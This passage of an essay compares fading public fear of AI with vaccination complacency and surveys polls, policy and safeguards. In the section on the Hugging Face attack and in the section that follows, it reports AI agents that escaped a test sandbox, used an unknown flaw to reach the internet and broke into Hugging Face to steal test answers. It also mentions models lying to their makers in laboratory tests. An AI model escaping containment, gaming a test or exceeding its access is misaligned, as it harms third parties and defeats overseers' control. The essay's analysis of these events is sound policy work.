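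Failed predictions are one possible explanation for the dip in concern. Most of the prominent warnings of 2023 gave no date, so strictly speaking they could not fail, but many people who heard them must have expected trouble soon. Some of them relaxed as months passed without any, and the few who had expected disaster within a year were right to relax. This explanation fits the timing of the dip but fits the recovery poorly, because 2025 was as free of catastrophe as 2024.

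Growing familiarity with AI does not explain the dip in concern any better. People who use AI at least weekly do view it more favorably. In June 2025, 51% of them expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one. But familiarity kept growing after the dip ended. The share of Americans who told Gallup they knew at least something about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who saw more harm than good rose eight points in a single year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, also found that use was rising as views became more negative. At the low point of the YouGov series, according to MarketingProfs, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36% of everybody else.

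Perhaps people heard less about extinction in 2024. That would explain why concern didn't dip at all on the Pew question, which is about daily life. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing the polls with a count of news stories about extinction.

### What drove the recovery?

AI has done visible harm, and some of the victims have been publicly identified. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Fraudsters used deepfakes of company executives on a video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in early 2024. By September 2026 news outlets were also covering rogue agents. The Express Tribune reported in a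 headline that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

Visible harm does not explain the changes in fear of extinction well. The Arup fraud and the first of these lawsuits came before the lowest YouGov reading, and the Raine lawsuit came after most of the recovery. Visible harm fits the Gallup series better, which was still at 31% in 2025 and rose only in the May 2026 survey. Job fears rose over the same year, especially among the young, whose view of AI also worsened most. The share of adults under 30 who expected job losses rose from 62% to 75%. But in April 2026, 74% of Americans told YouGov that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work, hours or pay to AI.

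Concern about extinction recovered as other views of AI worsened, which is the best clue to why it recovered. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who told YouGov they expected AI to be bad for society rose from 34% to 47%. Between March and June, more people also became very concerned about dependence on technology, loss of creativity, deepfakes and less face-to-face contact. People who were turning against AI in general seem to have become more willing to agree that it might end the world. If that is right, the extinction figure partly measures dislike of AI, and its recovery doesn't mean that millions of people had reconsidered the danger.

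### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September 2026. He accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that public attention to AI risk surged.

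None of this can explain the recovery in the table, because every figure there dates from June 2026 or earlier. It could have raised concern further, and the 61% among liberals in September suggests that it did, at least for that group. But YouGov compared that figure with one from 2023, so part of the rise may have happened before Coxon resigned.

The 73% was measured only once, in September, so it can't show whether Coxon had changed people's minds. Quinnipiac asked a milder question both before and after the warnings. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. Talk of extinction evidently didn't lead people to expect their own daily lives to get worse.

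About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were sincere when they warned that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. People usually trust the industry less than this. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Worried, but about other things first

Concern about AI does little for safety if people never act on it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. The poll found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

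A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but did not rank it among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank AI that high. So roughly one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction treated AI as a leading issue, about the same share as among voters in general. The figures are rounded, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters prioritized AI.

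Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, the magazine that ran the poll, thinks this is because the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see it in their own lives. YouGov's April survey supports him, with 61% expecting AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expecting it to affect their own life a lot. So does another result from Jain's poll, in which voters opposed a ban on automation for most industries but not for software engineering or manufacturing, where people have already encountered it.

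Some voters may have reasonable grounds for their ranking. They may believe that AI will probably end humanity in 80 years and still vote on the price of food, or they may doubt that any candidate would do anything about AI. Others may not have meant much by "likely", since people who really expect extinction ought to make at least some choices differently.

Jain compares the situation to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Polls beforehand showed that overturning Roe was unpopular, but gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would move AI up the list in the same way. The poll that ranked AI predates Coxon's resignation, so AI may rank higher now.

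### Downs's issue-attention cycle

A high level of concern with a low priority isn't quite what vaccination would lead one to expect. There, people stop protecting themselves because the disease no longer seems likely to reach them. The economist Anthony Downs described another way for attention to fade in a 1972 essay on the environment, "Up and Down with Ecology". He thought that many public problems pass through five stages:

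1. The problem exists and experts know about it, but the public takes little interest.
2. A dramatic event or a wave of publicity alarms people, and they are confident that something can be done.
3. They come to see how much a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines, as some people get discouraged, some get bored and some would rather not think about it. Another issue is usually arriving at its own second stage.
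5. The problem stays in the background and now and then recaptures attention. Any agencies and laws from the second stage tend to keep working.

In this account, people can lose interest in a problem without a working safeguard or a fall in harm, even while the problem gets worse. They no longer want to hear about it, but they may still believe it is serious.

The two accounts therefore imply different poll results. If the public has become complacent, like parents who have never seen measles, perceived risk should have fallen and stayed low until something terrible happened. If Downs is right, people could still see AI as just as risky while ranking it lower among their priorities, and a resignation or an essay could revive their interest. The record since 2023 looks more like the second account, since attention surged in September 2026 without a deadly catastrophe.

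Downs's account doesn't fit AI well either. The YouGov series showed a dip in stated concern, which his cycle doesn't require. There is also little sign that the sacrifices a solution would require have put the public off. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and in the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause while 31% wanted to continue, although respondents give up nothing by saying so. The cycle also works best for problems that don't affect most people. Downs expected concern for the environment to fade more slowly than concern about most problems, partly because people could see the pollution. AI changes every few months and more people use it every year, so they may keep finding new reasons to pay attention to it.

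### From Bletchley to Paris and after

Governments followed Downs's stages more closely than the public did. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain set up an institute to test advanced models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

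The mood had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, and investment took up much of the programme. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. In the same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

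Judging by their stated reasons, officials at the Paris summit became less cautious because of competition, although the summit also fell between the two lowest readings of public concern in the YouGov series. Vance talked about winning, the new American administration had taken office three weeks earlier promising to remove obstacles to AI, and European leaders feared being left behind. This is the third stage of Downs's cycle, in which people notice what they would have to give up to be cautious, and it closely resembles the competition that led companies to weaken their own commitments. Rivalry would have been reason enough, though some officials may also have thought the danger exaggerated because nothing had happened since Bletchley.

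Public concern had largely recovered by June 2025, but the federal government did not act on it for at least a year. American states did more. California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, and Illinois passed its own in July. In an April 2026 YouGov poll, 31% supported the federal government blocking such state laws, 40% opposed it, and 30% weren't sure. Three quarters wanted more regulation of AI.

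The September warnings revived discussion of the subject in Washington. According to The Express Tribune, Republicans and Democrats were debating how to combine safeguards with staying competitive with China, while Trump continued to dismiss talk of extinction.

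## Where the comparison with vaccination breaks down

Public fear of AI recovered after 2024 without anything like an outbreak, a recovery that the vaccination record gives little reason to expect. AI also differs from measles in several other ways. Some differences make complacency more likely, some mainly make it more harmful, and a few help.

### The product is also the hazard

Complacency weakens protection in both vaccination and AI safety, but with AI it also increases the hazard, because the system that might do harm is one people very much want to use. A parent who stops worrying about measles skips a vaccination appointment, but she doesn't seek more exposure to the virus. A programmer who stops worrying about her coding agent gives it bigger jobs and access to systems she used to keep it out of, which removes a safeguard and increases the harm it could do.

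A good safety record is also harder to interpret for AI than for vaccines. Health officials can compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children to see what the vaccine does. Chatbot users see only the finished product, which combines the model with most of its safeguards, so they can't tell whether the safeguards have any effect.

Fear of vaccines caused most of the fall in vaccination coverage in Britain, and AI has no close equivalent. Both British vaccine scares were about the safeguard, so frightened parents gave up protection. A frightening story about an AI system is about the hazard, so people who hear it are more likely to want extra protection.

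AI safeguards also have side effects, though the parallel with vaccines is distant. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, leading American models kept blocking its requests, because studying an attack looks a lot like preparing one. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) that defenders need open models without such restrictions. If stories like this became common, safeguards could lose support even though the danger stayed the same.

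For individual users, this difference probably makes complacency both more likely and more harmful, because every good result rewards them for relaxing and encourages them to hand over more. A sudden collapse in support for safeguards, like the one that followed the whooping cough scare, seems less likely.

### No toll from before the safeguards

An official who wants to persuade a parent to vaccinate can point to the hundreds of Americans who died of measles each year before the vaccine. There is no similar record of deaths from an AI catastrophe, so it is easier to be complacent about the risk. It is also harder to show that anyone is complacent, because nobody knows how large the risk is.

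The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. The probability of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that haven't happened yet, so observation now can't settle whether there will be one.

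They also reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

The asteroid example is less reassuring than it seems, because watching an asteroid is harmless, whereas the most informative test of whether a capable AI system would turn on its operators is to give it a real opportunity to do so. Astronomers also took the 2% risk seriously until they had ruled it out. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast AI 2027, disputes the idea that a risk can be given low priority once it has been labeled speculative.

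Still, the lack of a documented toll from AI may affect public fear less than one would expect. Measles had a well-documented toll in 1962, yet few people feared it. Fading memory supposedly drives complacency about measles, but people can't forget an AI catastrophe they never lived through. How afraid people are depends mostly on what they hear. The lack of a documented toll probably matters more to officials, who usually have to justify a costly rule with evidence of harm.

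### Records that go out of date

A measles vaccination from 1990 still protects against the measles virus circulating in 2026, but a safeguard that worked on last year's AI model may fail on this year's. The uneventful record that made people relax also comes from last year's model, so it may not predict how this year's will behave.

The Hugging Face attack shows how short a model's record can be. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, became widely available on 9 July 2026, after OpenAI discussed its safeguards with the government. Hugging Face disclosed the attack a week later. The other model was still unreleased, so it had no public record.

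A system's record can also fail to carry over when only its surroundings change. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting sepsis from the treatment for it.

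Vaccines change less often than AI models. Whooping cough returned in several countries after they switched to a newer vaccine that protected people less well, but that was one change in decades, while AI companies change their models every few months. Complacency about AI is therefore more dangerous, because a good track record can stop being a reliable guide without warning. It is less clear whether frequent change also makes complacency more likely. A new model might prompt users to start checking again, but if each version seems better than the last, they may trust the new one as much as the old.

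### A few developers instead of millions of parents

Measles vaccination depends on millions of families and tolerates some refusal. Herd immunity still holds if 4% of parents refuse the vaccine, as long as they are spread evenly across the country. AI safeguards depend on a handful of companies. If one developer out of five is careless and builds a dangerous model, the other four's safeguards do little to contain it.

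Competition between these companies resembles free riding in one respect. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, so a developer that delays a release to reduce the risk bears the whole burden of the delay but shares the benefit with its rivals. However, a developer finds it easier to keep a safeguard when other developers keep theirs, whereas a parent has less reason to vaccinate when other families do.

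In an example with invented numbers, five developers each choose whether to keep a safeguard. A developer that keeps it loses 2 points for every rival that has dropped it, because those rivals release sooner and win customers. A developer that drops it loses 3 points through lawsuits and lost trust.

- If all five keep the safeguard, keeping it costs nothing and dropping it costs 3 points, so they all keep it.
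- If three have dropped it, the other two lose 6 points each by keeping it and would lose only 3 by dropping it, so they drop it too.
- Once all five have dropped it, a developer that restored it alone would lose 8 points, so nobody goes first.

The vaccination game settles at a coverage level somewhat below the herd immunity threshold, because each refusal gives the next family a reason to vaccinate. In the AI developers' game, either all developers tend to take precautions or none do. They could slide towards taking none even if no developer misjudged the danger, but one or two complacent companies could also start the slide.

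In the same example, if a law made each developer lose 9 points instead of 3 for dropping the safeguard, each would keep it whatever its rivals did. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument from history. They write that American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines all raced to cut safety because they could push the costs of accidents onto other people. Regulation ended these races by making the companies pay.

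In their view, self-driving cars show that the market can also punish carelessness. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was set to shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they accept that social media went differently. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, while researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to people. If the harm from AI is hard to trace, or comes as a single enormous disaster, the market won't punish the developer in time.

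The leading AI companies are few enough for their heads to meet and coordinate, which the millions of parents deciding whether to vaccinate can't do. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 people at rival companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, later asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. The people calling for these measures are evidently still aware of the danger.

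Complacency may be less likely among developers than among parents, because developers see the warning signs themselves. But a single lapse by a developer does far more harm, and competition can lead a company to neglect safety even when everyone there is worried.

### When there may be no second chance

Measles outbreaks kill people, but they end, and afterwards more parents vaccinate. The worst AI failures might not end, because if people permanently lost control of AI systems, nobody could restore the safeguards. If each period of complacency carried a 2% chance of an irreversible failure, five such periods would together carry a chance of nearly 10%.

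The two cases differ most in how much harm a failure could do, which is why many people hope a smaller AI disaster comes first. Some security experts told Kahn and Forlini that governments might not act until there is a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979. A limited failure would prompt action on AI safety, as an outbreak prompts people to vaccinate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt it, and give several reasons in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

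The first is familiarity. Around 2010, they recall, people said the world would surely take notice if an AI system lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was roughly "a collective shrug". Each sign appeared in its least worrying form, in a contrived test and in a small share of runs, so people are already used to the behavior when a later model tries a little harder.

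Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. They most fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and don't think it would act clumsily enough for people to stop it. Any disaster that humanity survived would therefore come from a weaker system and would seem to be about something other than superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

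Learning from a failure also requires understanding it. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers can't trace misbehaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

Even a huge disaster may change little. Many experts thought COVID-19 might have escaped from a laboratory, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this possibility alone should have ended the riskiest virus research, but most of it continued. They allow that a small AI disaster could lead to a strong response, but only if people in government were already worried and had a plan ready. So they want governments to act on the warning signs they already have.

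### What followed the Hugging Face attack

This argument was tested in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. They took tens of thousands of actions with no human directing them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known attack that AI agents had planned and carried out by themselves, and complained that few people seemed ready to face what it meant.

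Washington did respond at first:

- On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Sam Altman to ask for a briefing. They were worried that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the attack while it was happening.
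- By 10 September, three senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill.
- On 15 September, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a bill of their own.

Then progress slowed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was hard to reach while President Trump opposed regulation. A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut". On 29 September, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, two of the senators negotiating the safety bill, confirmed to the same reporters that no committee would take it up before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

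That was ten weeks after the disclosure. In Texas, ten weeks of measles was enough to fill the clinics. Part of the reason for the difference is that a tested vaccine already exists. A frightened parent can get it for her child the same week without anybody else's agreement, while a frightened senator first has to agree with colleagues on what the safeguard should be. Ten weeks is also a short time for Congress, especially before an election, so the delay doesn't show that the warning had failed.

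The attack wasn't the main reason for the Senate talks. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to people close to the talks, the main reason for the bill was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The government had also taken some of its firmest steps before the attack. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed national security officials because it was so good at finding security flaws. In June, Trump set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The same week, the government put export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls forced Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

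The attack caused real damage and led to bills that stalled. A demonstration of what a model could do and one researcher's resignation influenced officials at least as much. Neither the hopeful account nor the pessimistic one predicts this very well. As with measles in the 1960s, fear seems to have depended heavily on what experts said.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested to Kahn and Forlini that warnings can have a cumulative effect. He said the attack might not have led to regulation by itself, but it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American regulators. His view implies that each new incident should get a bigger response than the last, while Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies a smaller one. Political attention grew from April to September, which favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, but binding federal rules have not followed.

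Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case that people draw different lessons. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligence, expected the attack to strengthen the case for controls. Delangue concluded that defenders need models with fewer restrictions, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted American policy to support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager thought governments were more likely to restrict such models. Doctors, at least, disagree less about what measles outbreaks show.

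There is also some evidence of familiarity inside OpenAI. Before the breach, its agents had turned a software storage tool into a makeshift message board and then used an unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Once the damage was public, though, OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed a release, roughly as an outbreak prompts parents to vaccinate their children.

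### The case for relaxing

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the decline in caution that others call complacency would be correct learning. They compare AI to electricity and don't think it is harmless or unimportant, but they expect its effects to arrive gradually, over decades, because people have to build products around a new capability and then change how they work. American factories got little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

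Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection, and found that most of them used decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations don't give a new system an important job until it has done well in less important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory.

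If this is right, a system earns trust through an uneventful record. A hospital may be right to check every result from an AI tool in the first year and one in twenty in the fifth, provided that the tool and the patients haven't changed and the hospital would notice mistakes. Continuing to check every result would then waste doctors' time. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that people who must approve every action would become a "rubber stamp", which is close to what the studies of permission prompts found.

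Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather rely on controls outside the model. Engineers can give a system access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and build in automatic cut-offs like the ones stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010. None of this requires developers to solve alignment first. In an article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

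For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from unpredictable events. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger cyber defences. These would help whether or not the worst fears about AI are right, and would keep working after public fear had faded. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider too much fear dangerous, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone who relied on it.

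The Hugging Face attack poses a problem for this position. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but OpenAI's models did their damage during a test, and one of them was unreleased. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone having decided that they were reliable enough to be given access. Giving AI systems more access gradually, as they earn trust, protects people only if the systems stay within the access they have been given.

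Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary engineering failure with an ordinary remedy. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected that OpenAI had failed to secure its test laboratory, and other specialists called for stronger controls outside the model, which the essay also recommends. This answer is fair as long as engineers can also contain the next model.

### What each side expects to see

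The two sides would read the same events quite differently.

| What to watch | If AI is a normal technology | If AI is on the way to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A big advance in the laboratory | Daily life changes slowly, as organisations adapt | AI speeds up AI research, and drastic change follows within years |
| AI in high-stakes work | Organisations wait for proof of reliability | Systems gain power before anyone has that proof |
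| Serious incidents | Engineers find the cause, and that kind of failure becomes rare | Retraining hides the problem, and it returns in a more capable model |
| Long periods of safe use | Concern should fall for the uses that have proved safe | Concern about future models should not fall |

A lack of AI disasters by 2029 would not settle whether people can safely relax, because both sides of the debate predicted it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for Asterisk in 2025 with three of the forecasters behind AI 2027, says that both groups expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025. The forecasters' median estimates for when AI would match top human experts at almost everything were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

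The two groups also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that tests will often miss misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Even the best-known argument for seeing AI as a normal technology does not justify a developer dropping its tests because its last few models behaved well.

A laboratory breakthrough would not settle the dispute either. Narayanan and Kapoor have said in advance that a leap in capability shouldn't count against them, because their argument is about how slowly such breakthroughs change the world.

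That is consistent, but it leaves few early results that could prove them wrong. They think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong "wholesale", and they accept that their view would have failed if someone developed and deployed AI at the level of top human experts within a decade. By then it might be late to find out. Incidents offer an earlier test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported in 2026 that their models had broken into real systems during testing, and all three have had time to secure their laboratories. If the next few generations of models don't break into real systems, the engineers were right to call it an ordinary failure.

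## What keeps safeguards in place when fear has faded

Narayanan and Kapoor want protections that would outlast public fear, and anyone who expects much worse from AI than they do has at least as much reason to want them. Health officials already rely on such protections because they can't count on each generation of parents having seen a child with measles.

Safeguards can keep success from leading to renewed harm in two ways. School requirements and automatic appointments keep people vaccinating after they stop worrying about the disease. Disease surveillance, near-miss reports and planted tests show people dangers they would otherwise not see, so that they don't underestimate the risk.

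### Trying to bring the fear back

A more obvious remedy is to frighten people again. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this with 1,759 American parents. Some parents read a correction of the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Others got one of three messages about the diseases: a list of symptoms and complications, a mother's account of her baby's stay in hospital with measles, or photographs of sick children. A control group read about the pros and cons of feeding birds.

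None of the messages made parents more willing to give MMR to a future child, and two of the frightening ones made vaccines look worse. Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, an estimated 7.7% of the control group thought serious side effects were very likely, compared with 13.8% after the mother's story. The photographs raised strong agreement that some vaccines cause autism from 8.9% to 12.6%. The correction reduced belief in the autism link, but in the same third of parents it cut the share very likely to vaccinate from 70% to 45%.

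Nyhan and colleagues think the story and the photographs made parents think of danger in general, and that parents then associated some of that danger with the vaccine. Parents who read the correction may have defended their view by thinking of other objections. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* adds that frightened people may deny a risk or stop listening, especially if they feel they can't do anything about it.

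The backfiring may be less common than this trial suggests. The effect of the photographs was barely statistically significant, and *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a later online experiment, did not reproduce a backfire driven by fear. Its participants were not very sceptical of vaccines, though, so it provides little evidence about the parents Nyhan and colleagues worried about most. Brewer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which information about the diseases raised confidence in vaccines.

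Frightening messages seem to change what people say about vaccination more than whether they get vaccinated. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that such messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured actual vaccination, against tetanus, and it found no difference.

A 1965 tetanus experiment, described in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), had the same result. After a persuasive lecture, only 3% of Yale students went for the injection. Among students who also got a campus map with the health centre circled, and who had to plan when they would go, 28% went, although the map didn't make tetanus any more frightening.

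### California's school requirement

After a measles outbreak linked to Disneyland frightened Californians in 2015, the state's legislators passed SB 277, which ended personal-belief exemptions from school vaccine requirements starting in the 2016–17 school year. Even a parent who sees no danger in measles must now vaccinate their child, get a medical exemption or find a form of schooling that the law doesn't cover.

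After California ended nonmedical vaccine exemptions in 2016, the share of its kindergartners with all required vaccines rose, from 92.8% in 2015 to 95.1% in 2017. To estimate how much of this rise was due to the law, Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues (2019), in *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions*, built a "synthetic California", a weighted mix of other states that had matched the real one before 2016. MMR coverage rose by 3.3 percentage points more in the real California than in the synthetic one. When they repeated the calculation for each of the other states, only North Dakota had a larger rise, and it had no new policy to explain it. California's result was therefore probably not due to chance.

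Coverage rose most in the counties where it had been lowest. The pattern was similar in New York State after it repealed its nonmedical exemptions in 2019. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* estimates that coverage outside New York City rose by 5.5 points in nonpublic schools, where it had been 84.1%, and by 0.9 points in public schools.

Some Californian parents sought medical exemptions instead, and these rose from 0.2% to 0.7% within two years. From 2021 the state required doctors to file new exemptions through a central database, and by 2024–25 the share had fallen to 0.1%, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025*.

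Another gap in the law has widened. The law doesn't cover pupils in home-based private schools or in independent study without classroom teaching, and it lets children with special education plans keep their services even if they lack required vaccines. The share of kindergartners who were in one of these groups and lacked required vaccines grew from 0.5% in 2016–17 to 3.1% in 2024–25. In El Dorado County, 95.6% of kindergartners in classroom-based schools had all their vaccines, but only 39.6% of those in virtual schools did. Many families may have chosen these programmes for reasons other than vaccination, since enrolment options expanded during the pandemic. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no rise in homeschooling linked to the law up to 2020.

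Even with these gaps, MMR coverage in California was 96.1% in 2024–25, compared with 92.5% nationally. The state has more than a tenth of the country's population but had only 25 measles cases in 2025, about 1% of the national total, according to PPIC's *School vaccination rates vary across California* (2026). Some of that may be luck, because one outbreak in a poorly vaccinated town could have made the count much higher. Only four other states allow no exemptions for personal or religious beliefs. Nationally, the CDC reports that the share of kindergartners with exemptions rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in one year.

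Legislators and health officials can weaken a requirement, but not quickly. Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced in September 2025 that he wanted to end all of the state's vaccine mandates. By the following June, the campaign was "dead for now" (Sheridan, 2026, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*). CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools* reports that the state tried again with a narrower rule, which would drop four required vaccines and widen exemptions. In October, a legal petition delayed that rule too (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*). After more than a year, Florida's officials still had not dropped the requirement, though a parent can skip a vaccination in an afternoon. Much of a mandate's value comes from this delay, because a short period of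 complacency isn't enough to undo the mandate.

### Appointments and reminders

Many unvaccinated people have never refused a vaccine. Brewer and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that about 60% of under-vaccinated young children had simply missed doses, while the parents of the other 40% had probably decided against them. A gentler measure than a mandate may be enough for the first group.

In one trial, a clinic sent some patients a letter saying that flu vaccines were available, and sent others a letter with an appointment already booked, which they could change or cancel. Of those with an appointment, 16% got vaccinated, compared with 5% of the rest. In an earlier trial of the same idea, the figures were 45% and 33%. Booking works because patients who do nothing still have an appointment. Even so, most patients in both trials didn't get the vaccine.

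Reminders have the strongest evidence of any measure in this section. *Patient reminder and recall interventions to improve immunization rates* (2018) pooled 55 studies with 138,625 participants and found that reminders raised the share of people vaccinated by about 8 percentage points. Telephone calls seemed to work better than postcards or automated calls.

A reminder helps people who want the vaccine but have forgotten to get it, so it won't do much for a parent who distrusts it. Clinics also have to keep sending reminders, and many don't because staff have more urgent work. Doctors who see too many prompts on their screens tire of them, much as programmers tire of permission prompts.

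### Finding danger before anyone gets hurt

Disease surveillance lets officials respond to an infection that the public can't see. In 2022 the UK Health Security Agency found poliovirus in London's sewage over several months. Nobody in Britain had been paralysed, and few parents of young children probably remembered polio. The government still offered an extra dose of vaccine to every child in London aged one to nine. No case of paralysis followed, but nobody can say how much the campaign contributed to that, which is another example of the preparedness paradox.

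Surveillance depends on complete records, which are easier to erode than a mandate because hardly anybody notices the gaps. Florida's proposed rule would also let families keep their records out of the state vaccine database.

Aviation has a similar system for near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

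The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic reports a mistake or a dangerous situation.
2. The report goes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details.
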